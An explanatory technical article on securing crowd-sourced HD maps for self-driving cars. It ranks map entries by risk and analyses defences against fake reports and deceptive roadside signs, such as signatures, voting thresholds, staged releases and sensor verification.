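The next table ranks the classes from most to least dangerous for a self-driving car that depends heavily on its map. The order is a judgement, because no study has tested all the classes under the same conditions.

| Entry | Main use | Can live sensors correct it? | How soon harm follows | Update interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrelines and lane boundaries | Choosing the path | Partly, less well at junctions | Seconds | Days to weeks |
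| Lane connections | Choosing the route | Poorly | At the junction | Days to weeks |
| Traffic lights | Finding the signal for a lane | Only if the software also looks for unmapped lights | Seconds | Days to weeks |
| Stop and yield signs | Giving way | Often, if the sign is visible | Seconds | Days to weeks |
| Poles and structures | Positioning | Partly, with motion sensors | Often at the next turn | Weeks to months for the 3D layer |
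| Speed limits | Choosing the speed | Often, after the car passes a sign | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks |
| Barriers | Limiting the path | Usually | Seconds | Days to weeks |
| Crossings | Slowing down early | Usually, unless something hides the person | Seconds, if someone is crossing | Days to weeks |

False and missing entries differ enough to need a separate comparison:

| Entry | False or altered entry | Missing entry | Basis |
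|---|---|---|---|
| Centrelines and lane boundaries | Car leaves its lane or stops | Less accurate path, or a path over the kerb | Altered lane measured in simulation, missing centreline measured against human driving |
| Lane connections | Forbidden or impossible turn | Detour or no route | False and missing routes tested in simulation, connections themselves reasoned |
| Traffic lights | Needless wait, or the wrong lane's signal | Car may run a red light | Missing colour measured, missing map entry reasoned |
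| Stop and yield signs | Needless stop | Car may not give way | Missing input measured in a weak test, the rest reasoned |
| Poles and structures | Wrong position if slightly misplaced | Fewer landmarks | False lidar data measured, wrong map entry reasoned |
| Speed limits | Too fast or too slow | Previous or default limit | Reasoned |
| Barriers | Stop or swerve | Late braking | Reasoned |
| Crossings | Needless slowing | No early slowing | Reasoned |

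Lane shape ranks first partly because it has the best evidence. Sato and colleagues changed a stored lane shape and measured how the car drove. None of the other studies here did this for any other class of entry. A comparable test of missing traffic lights could change the ranking.

### The same entry in different vehicles

A robotaxi that depends on its map may use all these entries with no driver to notice a mistake. Sato and colleagues write that Waymo requires an HD map before it operates in a new area, while Tesla's cars rely mainly on live perception and use basic map data for some navigation functions. They limit their conclusions to vehicles that depend on maps.

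Designers have good reason to rely on a map, because the roads it records rarely change. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) estimated from fleet data that up to 7 in every 1,000 map tiles, each 30 metres square, would have a change in lane geometry or crossings within five months. At any given moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of encountering a changed tile. A car that followed the map whenever its cameras disagreed would therefore usually be right, but this no longer holds if someone deliberately puts an error where cars will encounter it.

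A correct map can also replace much of what cameras provide. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner scored 93.7 with cameras, 86.6 with an HD map instead of cameras, and 72.9 with neither. Networks trained with a map can come to depend on it heavily. One model in *D2HDMap* (2026) scored 87.6 with an accurate stored map and 39.1 when the researchers removed it. Sato and colleagues expect tampering to do more harm in snow or where lane markings have faded, because the sensors then have less to compare with the map.

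A driver-assistance system that follows lane lines with its camera may use the map only to prepare for bends and speed limits ahead. A false centreline might then have no effect, while a false speed limit could make the car brake or accelerate. The driver can intervene but first has to notice the mistake, and a needless stop is easier to notice than a limit that is 10 km/h too high.

A speed-warning system uses an even smaller part of the map. Every centreline could be a metre out of place without affecting the warnings, as long as the system still matched the car to the right road. A false speed limit produces a wrong warning, and a missing one may produce no warning, but in both cases the driver still controls the speed.

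## Checking reports and map changes before vehicles rely on them

Fine-tuning a map model on road forks or cleaning the camera image can prevent some errors before a car reports anything. After a car uploads a report, the back end can check who sent it, compare it with other evidence and release the resulting map change to a few cars first. A car that receives the change can then compare the map with what its own sensors detect. Few of these checks work against both fake vehicles and misleading roadside objects.

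### What a digital signature proves

A car that signs its reports holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the back end knows the matching public key. The car calculates a signature s, and the back end tests it:

s = Sign(private key, report)

Verify(public key, report, s) = valid or invalid

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key sent exactly this report, because changing one digit of the report makes the signature invalid and nobody without the key can produce a valid one for a new report. The calculation uses only the report and the keys, so it doesn't test whether the report matches the road. If the detector mistook a poster for a 5 km/h sign, the report lists a 5 km/h sign and the signature is still valid.

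*Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, describes how connected vehicles manage such keys. Each vehicle has an enrolment certificate and signs its messages under separate certificates that don't identify it. Other vehicles can report its misbehaviour to an authority, which can revoke its certificates. The paper also classifies each kind of data by its need for confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity, but an honest car's report of a false sign can have all four properties.

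Authentication stops a program on a server from posing as 1,000 cars if its owner cannot obtain valid credentials. It also stops anyone from altering a report on its way to the back end. Neither authentication nor co-location records stop a compromised car with a valid key, or any attack that deceives a camera.

Signatures also protect map updates sent to cars. The back end signs each updated tile, and cars reject any tile with an invalid signature. Sato and colleagues recommend this kind of validation in their study of map tampering. The signed data should include a version number. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old tile with a valid signature and restore an outdated speed limit.

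Signing an update does not remove false entries that the back end has already accepted. Sato and colleagues expect government agencies and several private companies to share the management of HD maps, so one compromised contributor could spread false data through trusted updates. If each contributor signs its own data, the others can at least trace an error to its source and withdraw everything that contributor supplied.

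### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new types of vehicle. A manufacturer must operate a management system for cyber risks, and assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. Countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle regulations.

An annex to UN R155 lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including spoofed messages, Sybil attacks and attacks through back-end servers. To counter false messages, it calls for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of what it receives. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), the countries that apply the regulation adopted a supplement in June 2023 with better explanations and examples of spoofing. The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from suppliers and service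 providers, so its risk assessment still has to cover a map bought from another company.

A signed tile with a false speed limit would pass that check. The manufacturer must also consider relevant risks the annex doesn't list, which could include a poster that deceives mapping cars. But the regulation mainly governs how manufacturers manage risk. It doesn't specify how many cars must agree before a map changes, or require a test with a misleading sign.

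### Comparing a report with the stored map

Simple rules can reject some reports at once, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway or a sign in the middle of a lane. These rules catch careless forgeries and many accidental errors. A forged change from 50 to 80 km/h on a main road would pass, because road authorities make such changes.

More elaborate methods estimate whether the road has changed. Pauls (2024), in *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, describes one that Pannen et al. published in 2019. It runs two particle filters, which keep many guesses about a car's position and give more weight to those that fit the measurements. As *Trust, but Verify* explains, one filter uses satellite positioning and the car's measured movement. The other combines that movement with the lane lines and road edges that the camera detects. When the road has changed,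 these detections fit the map poorly, so a classifier uses the quality of the fit to detect changes. Combining several drives improved the results significantly.

Pannen et al. extended the method in 2020. Wijaya and colleagues explain that it divides the road network into short links and estimates the probability that each one has changed. If the probability is high enough, the method automatically starts updating that link. Both versions address ordinary changes to the road, not deliberate deception. *Multi-Session High-Definition Map-Monitoring System for Map Update* (2023) criticises the 2020 version for not distinguishing good information from bad, which would be a serious weakness against an attacker.

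The same paper proposes another method and reports an accuracy above 90 per cent on real driving data. Each car follows a map element through successive frames and calculates how likely the element is to exist. With a missed-detection rate m and a false-detection rate f, each frame changes the odds by a factor of

(1 − m) / f if the detector finds the element, and m / (1 − f) if it doesn't.

The car needs more than eight observations and a probability of at least 0.8 before it treats a detected element as real. It then compares the element with the map and sends the result to a server, which combines the results of several cars.

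The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. At the rates Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues consider typical (10 per cent for m and 2 per cent for f), one detection multiplies the odds that the sign exists by 45, and eight multiply them by about 17 trillion. If all eight detections come from one poster, the last seven add little evidence, but the car still calculates that the sign almost certainly exists. The experiments included ordinary detection errors but no attacker.

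Real map changes are so rare that researchers usually train change detectors on maps they have altered themselves. *Trust, but Verify* collected 1,043 drives, more than 200 of them with real changes, and found that detectors trained on artificial changes did considerably worse on real ones. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, attribute a similar gap to artificially outdated maps and offer a dataset with realistic ones. *RTMap* (2025) tests crowd-sourced mapping on the *Trust, but Verify* drives and adds positioning errors to make the test harder. None of these tests included objects placed beside the road to mislead detectors, and *Trust, but Verify* covers only lane geometry and crossings, not signs.

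Even a perfect change detector would not stop an appearing attack. It looks for differences between the road and the map, and a poster of a convincing false sign is such a difference. The detector would correctly flag the poster as new and might start the update that the attacker wants.

### Public maps and other sensors

A map can also serve as a check on the detector. Sato and colleagues' 2025 study mentions a defence of this kind, proposed by Sato et al. in 2024, that compares the route a car has detected with map data to stop attacks that would steer the car off the road. The defence therefore addresses deliberate deception of a car's live perception, not of a shared map.

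A back end could apply the same idea to a proposed map change. If a public map shows a side road where the fleet's reports show a continuous kerb, the conflict is a reason to delay the change. The public map has to be independent of the fleet's detections, or it would repeat their mistakes. The comparison would catch a missing branch at a fork, but an ordinary navigation map is too coarse to reveal a boundary half a metre out of place. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, the best-known public map, so an attacker might alter it as well.

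Lidar can correct camera errors caused by a shadow or a flat poster on the road. It helps less with a roadside poster, which has a solid surface much like a sign's. Lidar could confirm that an object is there without revealing that the camera had misidentified it.

Some researchers use crowd-sourced reports only to find places that may have changed, then send a survey vehicle to update the map. The survey vehicle has better sensors, and people can inspect its images. This is a strong defence against fake vehicles and deceptive posters, but it loses much of the time and money savings that led suppliers to use crowd-sourcing.

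A less demanding version would ask a few cars for a small picture of the disputed sign, which a person or a different detector could check before the change takes effect. Most people in the survey by Ma and colleagues did not mistake the disguised pattern for a real sign, so a human reviewer would have a good chance of catching it. Mobileye avoids uploading images because of privacy and bandwidth, but these concerns would matter less if the back end requested pictures only for unusual changes.

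### Different days, directions and detectors

Reports from several days and directions help remove errors caused by a parked van, a shadow or glare at a fork, but they don't reveal a printed poster that stays up for weeks and faces the only direction from which a real sign would be visible.

Reports from different detectors are useful if the back end counts them separately. Suppose 15 cars use detector A and 15 use detector B, and a poster deceives A 70 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent of the time. If at least 8 cars in each group must report a sign, the false sign passes about twice in 10 million attempts. A real sign that each car detects 90 per cent of the time passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

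The result depends on how well the attack transfers between detectors. If the poster deceives detector B 60 per cent of the time, it passes both groups in about 75 per cent of cases. A supplier would therefore need to test its detectors on the same misleading objects, since a different name or version number doesn't show that two detectors make different mistakes. The rule also does little against an attacker who creates fake reports and can label them as coming from either detector.

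### A fresh map or a robust one

Waiting for more reports makes a map more resistant to attack, but also slower to record real changes. Suppose someone leaves a misleading object beside the road for 10 journeys, and it deceives each car with probability 0.7, independently of the others. One back end adds an object if at least 15 of the last 30 journeys report it, while another requires at least 6 of the last 10.

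Under the slower rule, the object cannot enter the map, because 10 journeys produce at most 10 false reports. Under the faster rule, its chance of entering is

Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.85

The slower rule loses its advantage if the object stays longer:

| | 15 of the last 30 | 6 of the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| False object present for 10 journeys | 0% | 85% |
| False object present for 20 journeys | 42% | Over 97% |
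| False object present for 30 journeys | 99.4% | Over 99% |
| Average journeys needed to add real roadworks | 17 | 7 |

The last row assumes that each car detects the roadworks 90 per cent of the time. On a street with two mapping cars a day, the faster rule adds them to the map after three or four days and the slower one after more than eight. If the roadworks last a week, only 14 mapping cars pass, which is too few for the slower rule to add them.

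The faster rule also removes false entries sooner. If the back end deletes an object from the map once fewer than 6 of the last 10 journeys report it, the false entry disappears within five journeys after someone removes the object, if no further false reports arrive.

Counting journeys protects busy roads least, because an object doesn't have to stay there as long. If 10 mapping cars pass every hour, 30 will pass an object in three hours, compared with 15 days on the quiet street. A back end could therefore also require reports from at least three different days. An object left on any road for one afternoon would then not be accepted, but neither would a genuine change until at least the third day.

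Suppliers could add roadworks to a temporary layer quickly but wait for evidence from several days before adding a new speed limit or lane connection. *Trust, but Verify* suggests leaving temporary closures and lanes marked by cones to each car's own detection system. False cones would then affect only the cars that pass them, but cars would get no warning from the map of real roadworks around a bend.

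### Releasing a change to a few cars first

A supplier can send a new tile to a small share of its cars and watch for problems before sending it to the rest. It can also test the change on stored data before any car receives it. Esselborn, Misera and colleagues (2020) propose such a test in *Map Attribute Validation using Historic Floating Car Data and Anomaly Detection Techniques*. It evaluates updated map features using records of earlier drives. They designed it because driving functions usually stay the same after release while their map data keeps changing.

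Comparing a new speed limit with past driving speeds could catch a false limit whether it came from a deceptive poster, a fake report or an insider's change. For example, a limit of 5 km/h would stand out on a road where cars have always driven at 60 km/h. The test would probably miss a limit that is 10 km/h too high, because people often drive at that speed anyway. A genuine new 30 km/h zone would also conflict with old driving records, so a conflict is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

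A trial release needs enough traffic to reveal a problem. If a false entry makes a car brake sharply on 5 per cent of passes, the supplier needs 59 passes for a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one such event, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. On a road used by 200 cars a day, sending the new tile to 5 per cent of them gives 10 passes a day, so the trial takes about six days. The other 190 cars a day avoid any error in the tile during the trial, but they also lack the update if it is correct.

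Map companies disclose some of their procedures. In *HD Live Map Part 3*, a post by the mapping company HERE, Walker describes a second sign that a construction crew had added to divert trucks. HERE detected the sign, updated the map and began distributing the change in under 24 hours. Walker writes that most of HERE's updates need no human intervention. If the 24 hours began with the first report, HERE cannot have waited for several days of evidence before updating the map. Nuro's *Exploring HD Mapping That Scales* describes the conventional arrangement, in which people label the map by hand and vehicles look for differences from it while they drive. According to Wijaya and colleagues, TomTom combines automatic data fusion with its own survey vehicles.

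These descriptions don't include voting thresholds, results of tests with deceptive signs, or rules for releasing a change in stages. A supplier may have strict checks and keep them secret, partly because an attacker could learn from a published threshold how many cars to deceive.

### Checking the map from the receiving car

Live sensing is the last chance to catch an error. Pauls tested a system that checks each mapped traffic light and sign as the car approaches. It combines a camera with a high-resolution lidar and divides its belief about each element into three parts that add up to one:

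m(verified) + m(changed) + m(unknown) = 1

A matching detection adds to the belief that a mapped sign is still there. Lidar beams passing through the sign's mapped position add to the belief that it is gone. If a truck blocks the view, most of the belief stays in a third category, "unknown". A system with only the first two categories might treat the lack of visible change as confirmation, which would be dangerous at a junction where someone had removed a priority sign.

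The system verified a large share of lights and signs more than 50 metres ahead. In over 1,000 simulated changes, it never verified an element that had changed. If the cases were independent, the true error rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent. Pauls considers 50 metres a conservative distance for city driving at up to 70 km/h with comfortable braking of 3 metres per second squared. But excluding reaction time, stopping from 70 km/h at that rate takes 63 metres (v²/2a), and a vehicle can stop within 50 metres only from about 62 km/h or less.

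The test covered outdated maps, not attacks. After someone takes down a deceptive poster, the lidar would find empty space where the map has a sign. While the poster is still up, the lidar would find a surface there, and the system could verify the false entry if its camera also detected the poster as a sign. If a patch hid a real sign from the camera, the lidar would still detect the sign's surface, so the system would probably leave the element marked unknown rather than changed.

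Drones that share maps can use live sensing to judge both the data they receive and its sender. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of drones exploring buildings, tunnels, forests and caves. One compromised drone created fake teammates that reported walls where there were none. Most of the 2,350 simulated missions involved deliberate attacks, unlike the tests of map change detection.

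Each drone divides its map into small cells and remembers who reported each one. When it later sees a cell itself, it checks whether the report was right. If c of the n cells it has checked from one sender were wrong, it estimates that sender's true error rate r as

r ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c)

This is a probability distribution that narrows as the number of checks grows. The drone rejects the sender and deletes everything the sender reported once the probability that r exceeds 2 per cent is above 99 per cent. With 3 wrong cells out of 45, that probability is 98.7 per cent and the sender stays, but with 4 it is 99.8 per cent and the drone rejects the sender. In one mission, a drone wrongly rejected an honest teammate after finding 4 contradictions in 45 checked wall cells. Only one other honest drone was wrongly rejected in all the missions.

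The audit let the teams explore almost the whole space again, but it left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells in each honest drone's map when the attacker made its fake scans consistent with one another. Mahesh and colleagues therefore added further rules. A quarantine ignores data from any sender whose body no drone has seen. Another rule links each visible body to a single identity, so that a fake cannot claim to be a real drone nearby. The table gives the median number of false cells per honest map when one drone ran four fakes:

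| Defence | Fakes with consistent scans | Fakes placed beside real drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,726 | 17,098 |
| Audit and quarantine | 61 | 782 |
| Audit, quarantine and one identity per body | 60 | 57 |

A team without an attacker had 62 false cells, so the full defence removed nearly all the damage. Two compromised drones working together still left 1,386 false cells under the quarantine, probably because each confirmed the other's false data. The researchers did not test a drone that sends false data under its own identity. They note that signed messages would not stop it, although the audit would check its data like any other drone's.

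A mapping fleet could audit reports in the same way, by comparing them with what later cars detect at the same place. This should work against fake vehicles, as long as enough honest cars pass. A roadside poster is harder to catch because it causes false detections in the later cars too. The drones' audit does not count a mismatch as an error if a trusted teammate has reported the same thing. If a fleet copied that rule, cars with the same false detection would protect one another from rejection.
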